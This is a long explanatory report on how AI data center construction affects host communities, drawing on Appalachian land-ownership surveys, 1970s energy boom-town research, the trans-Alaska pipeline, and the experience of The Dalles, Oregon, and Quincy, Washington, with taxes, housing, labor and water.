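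These camps resemble company towns in that a worker who quits probably loses a bed as well as a job. But builders are short of skilled labor, so workers don't depend on a single employer. The Star's *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas* (2026) describes companies competing for crews with better food and entertainment. The article also reports that Target Hospitality, which serves steak to camp workers, supplies the food at a Texas detention center that holds migrant families. According to court filings, some families have complained of mold and worms in their meals. The firm declined to comment, the center's operator defended the food, and the government denied that conditions were poor. If the complaints are accurate, the company feeds workers who are free to leave much better than it feeds detained families.

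Data centers can hurt other local employers by competing for workers. In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI, Crusoe and Oracle are behind a 4-million-square-foot data center, the home builder Gene Lantrip told The Texas Tribune (2026) that houses take two months longer to build than before the data centers came. Data centers need many of the same licensed electricians as home builders. At least while construction lasts, this competition for labor crowds out home building when newcomers need homes.

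Where nobody provides a camp, crews find their own lodging, and some fill public campgrounds (Corbett, 2026, *The AI Data Center Boom Is Having An Unexpected Effect*). In Richland Parish, Louisiana, Kayla Caskey turned land handed down from her grandparents into an RV park for workers building Meta's $27 billion campus, according to Woodall's Campground Magazine's *La. Park Benefits From Meta’s $27B Data Center Proj* (2026). She knows the workers won't stay forever. A coal company that built houses stood to lose money on them when the mine closed, but here Caskey has taken on that risk, along with the chance of a profit.

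Tolman (2026) reports in *Industrial development boom drives Laramie County’s new workforce housing requirement* that Laramie County, Wyoming, has begun requiring temporary housing so that short-term construction workers don't strain its already low housing supply. If developers have to provide the housing, they also bear the loss when it empties. But a crew with its own dining hall and recreation room has fewer reasons to spend money at local shops.

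## Absentee ownership in land surveys and property records

Coal companies stopped housing most of their workers once miners had cars, but the companies kept their land. An outside owner with enough of a county's land can shape the county's future without employing anyone there, because nobody can build on that land without the owner's consent.

### Eighty courthouses

In spring 1977, floods left thousands homeless in central Appalachia. Relief trailers stood empty because there was no land to put them on, and the government refused to seize company land. Residents' groups formed a coalition, and its Appalachian Land Ownership Task Force received $130,000 from the Appalachian Regional Commission, a federally funded development agency, to find out who owned the region's land. In 1979 about 100 local researchers, many of them volunteers, went through the tax rolls of 80 counties in six states.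 The task force delivered its report in 1981 and published a version of it as the book *Who Owns Appalachia?* (1983).

The researchers examined the ownership of 13 million acres of land and 7 million acres of mineral rights, which in Appalachia often belong to someone other than the surface owner. Owners from outside the county held 72 percent of the recorded surface and 79 percent of the recorded minerals. Corporations held 39 percent of the surface and 68 percent of the minerals.

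Facing South's *Who Owns Appalachia?* (1982) repeated the surface figure as "nearly three-fourths", but the figure is easy to misread because the researchers left out most local landowners. They recorded outside and corporate owners with more than 20 acres, but local individuals only if they had more than 250. Outsiders held 38 percent of all the land in the 80 counties, or about 30 percent excluding national forests and other public land.

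Corporations held 76 percent of all the land in McDowell County and 67 percent in Logan County, both coal counties in West Virginia. Outside ownership was just as common in counties with little or no coal, where the owners were timber companies, public agencies and people with second homes. But corporations owned 50 percent of the recorded land in the coalfields, compared with 20 percent in counties without coal.

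### Seventy-six dollars a year

Outsiders paid about the same tax on surface land as local owners, roughly 90 cents an acre. The task force's evidence on minerals is stronger. More than three-quarters of mineral owners paid less than 25 cents an acre, and taxes on all the minerals in 12 eastern Kentucky counties totaled about $1,500 a year. In Martin County, Kentucky, a railroad subsidiary paid $76 a year in tax on coal that the tax rolls valued at $7.6 million.

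In 1976 Kentucky legislators set a tax of 31.5 cents on every $100 worth of unmined coal, which would have cost the subsidiary almost $24,000. The state mailed 7,000 forms to coal owners and mining companies, but no more than a third came back, and fewer than a tenth of those had adequate answers. In 1978 legislators cut the rate to a tenth of a cent.

To estimate the lost revenue, the task force valued coal by the royalties it would earn its owner over 50 years:

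value today = sum over all years of (tons mined that year × $2 royalty) / 1.20^(years from now)

The 1.20 reflects a 20 percent discount rate, which makes distant income count for little. At that rate, a property producing one ton a year, with output rising to three tons after 2000, was worth $12.50. The 80 counties mined 195 million tons a year, so their coal was worth $2.4 billion by this method. At average tax rates it would have yielded $21.7 million a year, compared with the $5.1 million that counties actually collected on all minerals.

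The forecast of tripled output was wrong, but the error has little effect on the estimate because income after 2000 adds only 78 cents to the $12.50. If output had stayed flat, the value would have been about $10 and the revenue about $17 million, still more than three times what counties received. West Virginia also showed that coal property could be mapped and revalued. It began mapping coal ownership in 1970, and by 1980 new valuations in 30 counties were bringing in about $8.4 million a year.

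### Schools, houses and other employers

The task force linked concentrated ownership to poor schools, a shortage of housing and a lack of other industry. Of the 29 rural counties where a few owners held an unusually large share of the land, 21 had below-average levels of education, compared with 21 of the other 43. This is weak evidence about schools, because mining once required little education and many graduates moved away.

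The evidence linking land ownership to housing problems is stronger. The task force counted land as unavailable if it belonged to corporations, public agencies or outsiders. Rates of overcrowded homes were high in 34 of the 38 counties where at least 40 percent of the land was unavailable, and in 14 of the 34 counties below that level. The correlation was 0.41, so unavailable land accounts for about a sixth of the variation in overcrowding.

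Interviews showed how ownership could cause the housing shortage. A miner in Harlan County, Kentucky, said the companies "won't sell a piece of land as big as a desk". Lenders often refused mortgages to people who didn't own the minerals under their homes. More than five lenders rejected Raymond Weaver, a post office worker in Tennessee, when he sought a loan to renovate the house on his 46-acre farm.

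Lack of land also held back other employers. In Mingo County, West Virginia, 35 percent of workers were in mining and 7 percent in manufacturing, and the only sizable manufacturer was reportedly leaving because it couldn't expand.

Coal could also explain all three problems, since it attracted the corporate owners, gave workers a reason to skip school, and discouraged factories from competing for labor. Outside the coalfields, the task force found no significant link between corporate ownership and overcrowding. Land specialists who reviewed the study for the commission said it sometimes treated correlations as causes without ruling out alternatives. They also noted that the researchers had not chosen counties at random and had often left out the companies' views. Barker (1986) concluded in *The relationship between ownership patterns and socioeconomic conditions in Appalachian communities*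 that ownership does influence social conditions, but this conclusion also rested on associations.

Absentee ownership has persisted in West Virginia even as the largest landowners have changed. Spence, Kunkel and colleagues found in *Who Owns West Virginia in the 21st Century?* (2013) that the largest owner was no longer an energy company but Heartwood Forestland Fund, a North Carolina timber investor with more than 500,000 acres. None of the ten largest owners had its headquarters in the state, according to the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, which co-published the study. Heartwood and the railroad Norfolk Southern together owned more than 51 percent of the private land in Wyoming County.

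Twenty-five corporations held nearly 18 percent of the state's private land. In 1974 the journalist Tom Miller had reported that outsiders controlled two-thirds of it, but he counted all outside owners and included minerals and leases, so the gap doesn't mean that outside ownership collapsed.

### Why people may not protest

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa, one of the survey's two principal authors, had already asked why people in such places so rarely rebelled. The book is about a valley on the Tennessee-Kentucky border where a London company, the American Association, owned most of the land.

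Gaventa, building on the political theorist Steven Lukes, describes power working at three levels. At the first, the company wins open disputes because it has more money and better lawyers. At the second, disputes never start, because tenants fear eviction, local officials depend on the company, and the people who could change anything are in London. At the third, people who have lost or kept silent for long enough stop thinking anyone could change their situation. Each level strengthens the others, since people who never challenge the company don't learn how to.

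Political scientists such as Nelson Polsby objected that researchers can't observe grievances people don't express. A researcher who assumes that quiet residents are suppressing a grievance may be substituting his own opinion for theirs. Gaventa responded by looking at what people do when the company's power weakens, and residents did organize against the American Association in the 1970s.

James C. Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), doubted that the powerless come to accept their position, because they often complain in private and keep quiet in public when protest is dangerous. Mancur Olson's work on collective action suggests a simpler reason for silence: each resident bears the burden of protesting, while everyone shares the gains. Neither objection much weakens Gaventa's second level, which requires only that people have good reason to keep quiet.

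Even winning a dispute may not raise taxes much. After a citizens' complaint, Tennessee ruled in 1971 that counties must tax coal reserves. Nine years later the average tax was still 15 cents an acre.

The theory is a poor guide to most data center disputes, because opponents have been loud and often successful, and residents seldom depend on a developer that hasn't built anything yet. The welcome that Tate found in eastern Kentucky is harder to interpret. It could be the resignation Gaventa described or a reasonable preference for tax revenue over an empty mine site, and Polsby's objection applies to anyone who claims to know which.

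### Local owners and outside owners

Two studies from the 1940s appear to show that towns do better when their economies are locally owned. C. Wright Mills and Melville Ulmer compared three pairs of American cities in *Small Business and Civic Welfare* (1946) and found better living conditions where small local firms dominated than where a few large ones did. Walter Goldschmidt compared two California farm towns, Arvin and Dinuba, whose farms produced crops of similar total value. Dinuba, surrounded by family farms, had nearly twice as many businesses as Arvin, where large farms relied on hired labor. Dinuba also had more schools and civic groups.

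Both results are open to doubt. Irving Fowler studied 30 small cities in New York State in the 1950s and found no such advantage for small business. In 1984 Michael Hayes and Alan Olmstead argued that Arvin and Dinuba were poorly matched for comparison, because Arvin was younger and closer to a large city.

The Appalachian Land Ownership Task Force cites a comparison of Alabama counties in which the ten with the smallest farms had almost twice the median income of the ten with the largest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of farm size, because the small-farm counties were mostly in the Appalachian north, while large farms were typical of the old plantation belt, where slavery and segregation had kept many people poor.

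These studies also conflate firm size with ownership, although a large firm can be locally owned and a small one can belong to outsiders. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a data center would do more for a county if local people owned it.

### Old landholdings and new projects

Kollar (2026) argues in *From Coal to Cloud* that West Virginia's history of concentrated ownership is shaping where and how data centers arrive. The central idea is "powered land", a package of land, permits and electricity that firms outside the technology industry assemble and then sell or rent to data center operators and AI companies. Kollar adds that state legislation, including the 2025 data center law, protects this business from local resistance. Residents also see only fragments of a project, while the firms involved can see all of it.

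Concentrated ownership makes a large site easier to assemble. Corporations held 45 percent of the land in Wise County, Virginia, in the 1981 survey. Route Fifty's *The data center rush in Appalachia* (2026) describes plans there for an energy hub on 65,000 acres of former coal land, with a 450-acre "Data Center Ridge". A developer dealing with many small owners may need all of them to agree, and any of them can refuse, as the Kentucky farmers who turned down $26 million did. But developers have also found sites in farm counties with no coal, so concentrated ownership inherited from coal can speed up a project, though it is not necessary.

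The harm from owners keeping land off the market applies less well to data centers. A 2,000-acre campus would take up less than 1 percent of McDowell County, where corporations held 76 percent of the land. It could occupy the best flat site, but it couldn't take up enough land to cause a county-wide housing shortage.

### Projects without a name

Tucker County, West Virginia, has about 6,700 people (Adams, 2026, *How Residents Of A W.Va. Tourist Destination Are Responding To Data Center*). Its towns of Thomas and Davis had turned from coal and timber to tourism. They learned that a large data center might be coming from an air permit application that a company called Fundamental Data filed in March 2025 for a gas-fired power plant nearby, according to Brookings' *Will a data center be good for Thomas and Davis* (2025). Fundamental Data's *Division of Air Quality Permit Application Submittal*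 (2025) lists the company's address as an office suite in Purcellville, Virginia.

State regulators let the company black out emissions data and other details as trade secrets, according to Schulz, in *State Regulators Hear Two Days Of Evidence In Appeal*. They then approved the plant as a "synthetic minor source", a plant that could pollute enough to face stricter rules but has accepted limits that keep it below the threshold. The West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Notice of Appeal* (2025) objects to both decisions. Without the emissions figures, outsiders can't judge whether the limits are realistic.

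A state board rejected the appeal in February 2026. In August an appeals court dismissed two related cases because it lacked jurisdiction, and the opponents planned to go to the state's highest court (Coyne 2026, *Advocacy groups to ask State Supreme court to decide jurisdiction*). A year after the permit, no court had ruled on whether the secrecy was lawful.

Some developers use a shell company, a legal entity with little business of its own that keeps a larger firm's name out of public records. In 2019 the Washington Post reported that Google had sought tax breaks in Midlothian, Texas, under the name Sharka LLC. The public filings don't establish that Fundamental Data is a shell, but either way residents can't tell from the applicant's name who will pay for the data center, run it or rent it.

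Officials often know more but have signed confidentiality agreements. Developers have a fair reason to want these early on, since landowners raise their prices when they learn a rich company is buying, but that reason disappears once the developer controls the site. If the agreement lasts until the vote, residents can't look up how the company has treated other places. Some state legislators have proposed banning such agreements.

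Coal companies were secretive too. Around 1980, officials in Scott County, Virginia, at least knew to ask Consolidation Coal about a possible new mine, but the company told them nothing.

### Developer, lender, operator, tenant

Even when every name is public, several companies may have different roles in one data center. A single technology company can fill most of these roles, as many hyperscale owners do. The table shows what usually follows when the roles are separate, though contracts and state laws vary.

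| Party | Local taxes it pays | What residents could sue it over | What it could promise a county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Property tax on the land until it sells | Little after a sale | Limits on use, written into the deed or lease |
| Developer | Property tax on the site and buildings it owns | Breaking its permits or agreements | Roads, noise limits and payments |
| Lender or investor | Usually none | Little, unless it takes over the site | Little directly, though its loan terms may restrict the developer |
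| Operator | Tax on any equipment it owns | Noise, pollution and accidents | Generator hours and local hiring |
| Tenant | Tax on its computers, where the state taxes equipment | Only its own conduct | How long it will stay |

The tenant has the most influence over the county's future revenue because it decides whether to buy the next set of computers, but it has usually promised the county nothing. The developer makes the promises and may sell the site as soon as it is finished. If the developer is a shell company, a county that wins in court can generally collect only what the shell owns, unless the parent company has guaranteed its obligations.

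Property tax is a safer claim because a county can place a lien on land and buildings, whoever owns them, and can eventually force a sale. Computers are less secure collateral because the tenant can remove them.

### An asset the assessor can see

The comparison between data centers and coal is weakest on property tax. Assessors in the coalfields had a saying that "you can't assess what you can't see", but a data center is easy to see, and its construction costs and equipment purchases leave records. Assessors and owners may still argue over how fast the computers lose value. Even so, an outside owner who pays full tax on a billion-dollar building is very different from one who paid $76 a year on a coal seam.

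Unassessed coal was only part of the problem in Martin County. The tax rolls did value the railroad's coal, but the bill was $76 because legislators had set the rate close to zero. Legislators can also keep a data center's bill low by waiving its taxes.

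## Field studies of boom towns and of data center construction

A data center's construction crew needs housing before the data center pays its first full tax bill. Sociologists studied this stage of development closely in the 1970s, when high energy prices led companies to open mines and build power plants beside small towns across the American West. *Energy Boomtowns & Natural Gas* (Jacquet, 2009) reviews that research. By 1977, federal auditors had counted 131 western communities affected by energy projects, and sociologists classed at least 25 of them as boom towns.

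### Gillette and the theory of the boom town

ElDean Kohrs, a clinical psychologist in Gillette, Wyoming, wrote the best-known description in this research. His 1974 conference paper describes a housewife who spends the day fighting mud in a crowded mobile home and snaps at her husband when he returns from a 16-hour shift. The husband goes back downtown and spends the night at a bar. Kohrs called this the "Gillette Syndrome" and linked it to divorce, alcoholism, truancy and a suicide attempt rate of one per 250 people. News media around the world repeated the account.

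John Gilmore's 1976 article in *Science* described a loop, which he called the "problem triangle," that could make conditions in a boom town keep getting worse. People arrive faster than the town can add classrooms, doctors and houses. Life there becomes unpleasant, so workers quit or move from one employer to another, and productivity and profits fall. Lower profits leave less money for public services, and investors grow reluctant to build shops and homes, so the original shortage gets worse.

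Gilmore thought that a town could usually handle growth of 5 percent a year, but that its labor market, housing market and public finances would break down above 15 percent. A town doubles in size in about 14 years at 5 percent and in about five at 15 percent. Jacquet notes that researchers never agreed on the thresholds, because towns differ in size and spare capacity.

Gilmore also described how attitudes change during a boom. Residents are enthusiastic at first and assume that other towns' problems won't happen to them. They become uncertain as the newcomers become noticeable, and come close to panic when services are overloaded and officials realize that new revenue won't cover the cost soon. Eventually the town identifies its main problems and starts planning for them.

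Much of the trouble comes from timing, because crews need water, police and schools immediately, while the tax revenue may take years to arrive. The revenue may also go to a different government from the one serving the crews. Ann Markusen pointed out in 1978 that the place that houses the workers often has no authority over the project and no claim on its taxes. A data center causes the same problem if its crew lives in a neighboring county.

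### How much disruption there was

In 1982 the sociologist Kenneth Wilkinson and three colleagues attacked the whole literature on social disruption in western towns. Freudenburg (2011), in *Evidence and Assertions in Assessing Human Factors*, quotes their verdict that its claims rested on "undocumented assertions, questionable interpretations of evidence, and superficial analyses." They argued that social problems had increased only because the population had grown. Kohrs's paper was easy to criticize. Wilson (2007) notes that Kohrs's wife, Jane, wrote a doctoral dissertation that essentially refuted the Gillette Syndrome.

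Freudenburg, who studied such towns for 35 years, came to a position between the two sides. Later research found that crime in American energy towns had risen three times as fast as population, so a town that doubled in size would have four times as many crimes, or twice as many per resident. It found no such clear pattern for divorce. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore seem to have been wrong about crime but closer to right about family breakdown.

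Freudenburg's explanation is that residents of a small town know most of the people they meet, which deters lawbreakers and helps parents keep an eye on children. In a boom, a suspect who would once have been "Ruth Johnson's nephew, Frank" is a teenager nobody recognizes. Freudenburg rejects the idea that energy workers are worse people, since young single men drink more than older married women whether they work on a rig or a ranch. But age probably matters too, because a boom that brings in mostly young men would raise crime per resident even if each of them behaved like any other man his age.

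Survey results differ from the crime figures. Krannich, Greider and Little surveyed random households in four small western communities for *Rapid Growth and Fear of Crime* (1985). People in the boom towns reported no more experience of crime than people elsewhere, but they were significantly more afraid of it. The mismatch may arise because a fight between two men from a work camp enters the police records but would seldom come up in a household survey. Camp workers are also hard to survey. In research on Evanston, Wyoming, described in *Perceived Well-Being and Personal Stress in an Energy Boom Town*, only 11.4 percent of 640 camp workers (about 73 people) returned their questionnaires.

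Teenagers may have suffered more than other residents. Freudenburg writes that longtime adult residents could mostly avoid the newcomers, but their children sat in class with newcomers every day.

Wilson thinks the researchers saw what they expected to see. In Colstrip, Montana, where a power company built a mine and power plants from the early 1970s, one sociologist called the newcomers "people pollution." A company rule against hiring spouses kept most wives out of work there, and many were bored and isolated. In response, they started a library, a welcome group and a Bible study that later split into several churches. Wilson's interviews are a useful corrective, but they probably missed people who hated Colstrip and left.

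Wilson also reports that a volunteer group that helped battered women handled about 24 cases a year until 1986, when 73 women called. The construction boom was over by then, but the increase may have little to do with the bust, because more people had heard of the group and many calls came from the neighboring Northern Cheyenne reservation.

### Delta, Utah, before and after

Researchers did most of their work at the height of a boom, so they rarely knew what a town had been like before or what became of it. Delta is an exception. Its boom came from the construction of a large coal-fired power plant in the 1980s, which makes it a better match for a data center town than a drilling town is. Jacquet describes a study by Ralph Brown and others that followed Delta before, during and after the boom. Residents viewed the negative effects as worst early on, before the fastest growth. That fits Gilmore's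 account of uncertainty and suggests that not knowing what was coming bothered people more than the crowding did.

Fear of crime fell after the boom, though not equally for everyone. *Rural migration, rapid growth, and fear of crime* (Hunter, Krannich and Smith, 2002) compared lifelong residents of Delta and Evanston with people who moved in during the boom and people who came later. Those who arrived during the boom were the most afraid. *Fear of Crime in Rapidly Changing Rural Communities* (Krannich, Berry and Greider, 1989), which studied four communities at three points in time, found that fear depended more on changes in the town, social ties and experience of crime than on personal characteristics. This helps explain the difference, because people who arrive mid-boom have few ties and know the town only in its most unsettled years.

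Together, the surveys support a modest version of the boom-town theory, in which the disruption is real but mostly temporary. They can't show what happened to people who moved away because of the boom.

### A gas boom in the 2000s

Jacquet checked the old theory against Sublette County, Wyoming, which had fewer than 6,000 people when drilling took off in 2000. The number of rigs rose from 2 to a peak of 56 in the summer of 2006. About 1,500 temporary workers lived in the county at any one time, adding 21 percent to its population. They typically worked 12-hour shifts for a week, then went home for a week, so about 3,000 different people passed through, and institutions such as the courts had to deal with both rotations.

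Official figures missed most of these workers, who lived in camps, motels and RV parks, because state and federal population estimates rely on records such as building permits and driver's licenses. Jacquet used other measures, including ambulance runs plotted against the number of rigs. A county expecting a data center crew could use similar measures.

Average pay in Sublette County rose from $25,324 in 2001 to $51,694 in 2007, and pay in hotels and restaurants rose from $11,817 to $26,016. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation was far too low to explain the increase. Waiters gained, but café owners had to pay higher wages, and retired people on fixed incomes faced higher prices. This is the competition for labor that causes crowding out, and the county was small enough for a few thousand workers to set it off. Jacquet concludes that drilling can still produce the classic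 boom-town effects if the community is small enough.

### The trans-Alaska pipeline

A gas field or a mine keeps some of its workers for decades. A pipeline is more like a data center because it takes thousands of people to build and far fewer to run. Oil companies built the Trans-Alaska Pipeline between 1974 and 1977 to carry oil from the Arctic coast to a port in southern Alaska. *The Alaskan Labor Market during the Pipeline Era* (Carrington, 1996) describes it as the largest privately financed construction project in history.

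The Alaska pipeline project created 50,000 jobs each summer in a state that had only 95,000 jobs in 1970, according to Black and colleagues. The 50,000 figure probably includes more than the construction crews. ISER (1976), the University of Alaska's social and economic research institute, put direct employment on the line at just over 22,000 at its peak, not counting support staff. By either count, no American county has hosted a data center that was both as large relative to the local economy and as far from other labor markets as the pipeline was.

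Carrington used Alaska's pipeline boom to study how a labor market responds to a surge in demand that everyone expects and knows will end. Wages moved freely, and people worked longer hours. Employment grew in most industries, but not in manufacturing or government. Carrington suspected that manufacturing didn't grow because Alaska's factories were in the southeastern panhandle, far from the pipeline, rather than because the boom crowded it out.

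The Alaskan pipeline's effect was so large that Carrington could measure it from statewide figures without a comparison group. That would not work for a data center, whose effects are far smaller. Black and colleagues add that the pipeline needed a great deal of skilled labor and brought in almost all of it from Texas and Oklahoma. Data centers also rely on traveling electricians and pipefitters, so the pipeline is a better guide to them than 1970s coal mining, for which almost any local man of working age would have been qualified.

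If wages fall as easily when the work is finished as they rose during it, employers can keep more people on, though each of them earns less. We can't tell from Alaska how well this works elsewhere, because oil began to flow in 1977 and brought the state a large new income. Alaska Economic Trends' *Long Term Retrospective* (1999) lists a boom and recession in the 1980s separately from the pipeline boom. A county with a finished data center also gets new income, if it hasn't waived the taxes.

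### Two towns with data center crews

The size of the host region makes a great difference. Richland Parish, Louisiana, had about 20,000 residents at the 2020 census. When Meta announced its data center there in December 2024, it expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. If the whole crew lived in the parish, it would add 25 percent to the population, slightly more than the gas crews added in Sublette County. Spread over two years, the population would grow about 12 percent a year, which is between Gilmore's two thresholds.

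Richland Parish is unlikely to house all of the data center's workers. Boom-town studies found that larger, established towns drew the most newcomers, even when smaller towns were closer to the site, and some found that construction workers were more willing than permanent staff to commute a long way. The city of Monroe is less than an hour's drive to the west, so it will take on some of the strain on housing and roads and get some of the spending, while the property tax stays in the parish.

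Abilene, Texas, has roughly 125,000 people, so even a crew of 6,000 would add less than 5 percent to its population. By Gilmore's standard, the city should cope easily. But home builders there are already losing time because data centers need the same electricians, so a shortage in one trade can cause problems even in a city large enough to absorb the whole crew. This competition for workers also complicates the job figures, since some of the gains in construction employment around data centers may be existing jobs that moved within the industry, according to the consultancy TIP Strategies (2026).

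Promises of local hiring deserve similar caution. Lovejoy and Little, who studied energy projects in the Southwest in the 1970s, found that fewer residents wanted the new jobs than their communities had expected. Many lacked the skills, and some were put off by unpaid training. Newcomers tended to earn the most. Long-time residents did no worse than their counterparts in similar towns without a boom, but this was well short of what developers had promised.

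### Three ways a boom can end

The most predictable bust comes when the crew finishes its work. Jacquet reports that almost all the boom towns studied in the 1970s and early 1980s had a severe downturn at the end of construction or drilling, and that a collapse in prices was the cause in fewer cases. This supports the construction slump more directly than the county comparisons do, because the busts in the county comparisons followed falling prices. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because researchers went to the towns that had grown fastest, where a downturn was most likely, and seldom stayed to measure it.

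Colstrip's population fell from about 6,000 at the height of construction to 3,500. It kept that many because its mines and power plants needed workers. Richland Parish would keep far fewer. Even if all 500 of Meta's permanent workers moved there, each in a household of three, the parish would gain 1,500 residents, and some of the jobs will surely go to people who already live nearby.

Towns make this kind of bust worse by planning for the boom to continue. Jacquet notes that many population forecasts assumed that construction would never end, and that developers often promised a second phase that didn't happen. Towns also need houses and services during the boom to attract other employers, but they may have too many of both afterward.

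A project can also stop halfway. In western Colorado, companies spent the late 1970s and early 1980s preparing to extract oil from shale, and towns such as Rifle and Parachute filled with workers. Exxon, the largest developer, abandoned its unfinished plant in May 1982. Gulliford (1991), in *The oil shale boom & bust in Colorado*, writes that the collapse came just as planners, teachers and social workers had begun to make the towns function, and that thousands of newcomers left as quickly as they had come.

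An unfinished data center is worse for a county than a finished one with few jobs. Most of the money in a data center goes into equipment, and developers install the computers last. If the developer stops before that point, the county may have paid for roads and water lines without getting most of the property it expected to tax. Unlike a shale plant, though, a partly built campus can still operate if the owner finishes, for example, two of its four buildings.

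Canceling a project before construction does little damage. TIP Strategies cites an estimate that 40 percent of projects that met local opposition were eventually canceled. Many of these probably never broke ground, so nobody had built apartments for their crews.

The third kind of bust is the closure of a working site. Mining companies built most of Jeffrey City, Wyoming, to serve uranium mines, and paid for its streets, schools and swimming pool. High Country News recounts that when the uranium market collapsed around 1980, the companies laid off hundreds of workers and many people left. Closing a data center would reduce a county's revenue more than its population, and other electricity customers could be left paying for the site's power lines.

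Construction jobs end whatever happens to the AI industry, but it has become easier to imagine a project stopping halfway since shares tied to AI fell sharply in November 2026. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and the chance that the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Developers that depend on borrowing are more exposed than companies that can pay for a campus out of their profits.

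The Kansas City Fed's *Data Centers Are Likely to Benefit Some Tenth District Economies* forecasts local gains both during construction and afterward, but describes the path of construction as uncertain and likely to depend mainly on electricity supply and government policy. A new law or moratorium usually stops projects that haven't started. A power shortage can do more harm, because it can leave a finished building without a grid connection after the construction crew has gone.

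Closure is the least plausible of the three for campuses that have just opened. Their owners have already paid for the buildings and computers, so until the computers need replacing, shutting down would save only the running costs.

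## Case reports from places that have hosted data centers longest

Google opened its first company-owned data center in 2006 in The Dalles, Oregon, long enough ago for the company to have replaced the computers several times. Microsoft and Yahoo began building in Quincy, Washington, at about the same time, and Facebook broke ground in Prineville, Oregon, in 2010. Loudoun County, Virginia, has hosted data centers longer, but it is a wealthy suburb of Washington, DC, so it is not a good guide for a remote county.

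Reports from these towns are biased because journalists visit places where the companies stayed and expanded, and rarely visit towns that courted a data center and lost it. The Dalles and Prineville also got their first data centers during or soon after a slump, so almost any later year was going to look better. Comparing each town with its neighbors helps correct for the recovery, but not for journalists' choice of towns.

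### The Dalles, Oregon

Harvey Aluminum opened a smelter in The Dalles in 1958 to use cheap power from a new dam on the Columbia River. According to Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*, the smelter employed more than 1,000 people at its peak, including one in eight of the city's adults. A later owner, Golden Northwest Aluminum, shut it in 2000, when it had 525 workers, because the electricity had become worth more than the aluminum. The Spokesman-Review's *Two More Aluminum Smelters Limiting Operations* describes a deal to send the plant's cheap federal power into a tight market until the following October while keeping the workers on full pay, but the smelter never reopened.

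Golden Northwest also cut production to a tenth of capacity at its 700-worker smelter across the river in Goldendale, Washington. The plant closed in 2003, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Columbia Gorge Aluminum*, and the site still needs cleaning up. Klickitat County, which includes Goldendale, lost more smelter jobs than The Dalles and did not get Google, so it gives a rough idea of how The Dalles might have fared without the data centers.

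Klickitat has done about as well. Its income per head was $53,305 in 2022, according to the Washington Regional Economic Analysis Project's *Klickitat County vs. Washington Comparative Trends Analysis*. Grimoldby (2024), in *Per Capita Personal Income in the Columbia Gorge*, gives $52,093 for Wasco County, which includes The Dalles. Klickitat had been further ahead: MCEDD, the regional development district, reported that the county's income per head rose from 74 to 93 percent of the national average in the ten years to 2016, but by 2022 it had fallen back to 81 percent.

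Between 2003–2005 and 2022–2024, the number of people in poverty rose 13 percent in Wasco County and fell 8 percent in Klickitat, based on the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Estimate of People of All Ages in Poverty in Wasco County, OR* and the matching series for Klickitat. These figures compare three-year averages because the Census Bureau's yearly estimates are noisy.

Klickitat had its own advantages, including wind farms and Insitu, a drone maker that Boeing bought in 2008. The comparison shows only that any gain Wasco got from Google was too small to stand out against other changes, not that Google held Wasco back.

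Google employs about 200 people in The Dalles. Fortune found that a supermarket and the cherry growers' cooperative each had more full-time workers. The owners of a laundry and a gym said they got little business from Google, which has its own cafeteria and gym on site.

The tax money is much larger than the payroll, but it came late. Google's first data center had a 15-year exemption, and by 2018 the county put the company's tax breaks at just under $140 million (Associated Press, 2018). Google paid $5.1 million on the building when it joined the tax rolls in 2022. *Google to retool 2006 Data Center* (Peterson, 2025) reports that Google's bill two years later was $3.69 million.

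A new building then more than made up the difference. Peterson (2026), in *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally*, explains the terms, which city and county officials negotiated in 2021. The building and its contents are worth about $1.2 billion, but Oregon law caps the taxable value at $100 million for 15 years:

property tax $1.55 million + community service fee $2.5 million + guaranteed payment $5.75 million = $9.8 million

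At the same tax rate, the full $1.2 billion would bring in about $18.6 million. People in The Dalles quote such different figures for the discount because it is 92 percent if they count only property tax and a little under half if they include the fees.

Schools have gained less than the totals suggest. The local school district was not entitled to any of the community service fee, but the other taxing districts agreed to give it the largest share, $752,500. In 2023 the district asked voters to approve borrowing up to $140 million to replace a high school in its 82nd year, according to Columbia Community Connection. An opinion column in the same outlet, *Tax Breaks, Water Use, School Cuts*, cites an estimate by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that tax breaks cost the district $7.87 million in 2024, or $2,764 per student. Oregon evens out school funding among districts, so much of that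 loss probably fell on the statewide pool.

The main dispute is about water, especially secrecy over how much is used. In 2021 a reporter for *The Oregonian* asked how much water Google used. The city called the figure a trade secret and fought the newspaper for more than a year, while Google paid the city's legal bills of more than $215,000. The city gave in in late 2022 after Google told it to stop, according to the mayor.

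Ehrlich (2026) reported in *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* that Google's water use in the city rose from 104 million gallons in 2012 to 434 million in 2024, while the population grew 12 percent to about 16,200. The 2024 figure is a third of the city's supply. City officials say a planned reservoir expansion is for residents, not Google. While the smelter ran, it and the cherry growers pumped about three times as much groundwater as rain and snow replaced.

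### Quincy, Washington

Quincy grew apples and potatoes before the data centers came and still does, so the data centers did not replace an industry that had closed. Data USA's *Quincy, WA* lists 781 residents working in farming, fishing and forestry in 2024, more than in any other group of jobs. The town grew from about 5,000 people in 2000 to 7,922 in 2023.

Microsoft and Yahoo came to Quincy, Washington, for the hydropower even though local governments offered no property tax breaks, as La Corte and Lieb reported in *Revenue soars in Washington town that became data center hub*. Washington's legislators later exempted the equipment from sales tax to keep up with other states. Oregon has no sales tax, so the companies had some tax advantage in either state, but Quincy kept its property tax, which pays for local services.

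Grant County has 29 data centers, most of them in Quincy, and they helped raise yearly property taxes from roughly $4 million to $54 million over nearly two decades, according to GeekWire. Quincy renovated its high school with a $108 million bond, and property taxes on data centers covered most of it, WBHM reports. Because property values have risen, residents will probably pay for the town's new hospital at a lower rate, and for fewer years, than they voted for, according to Quincy Valley Medical Center (2026).

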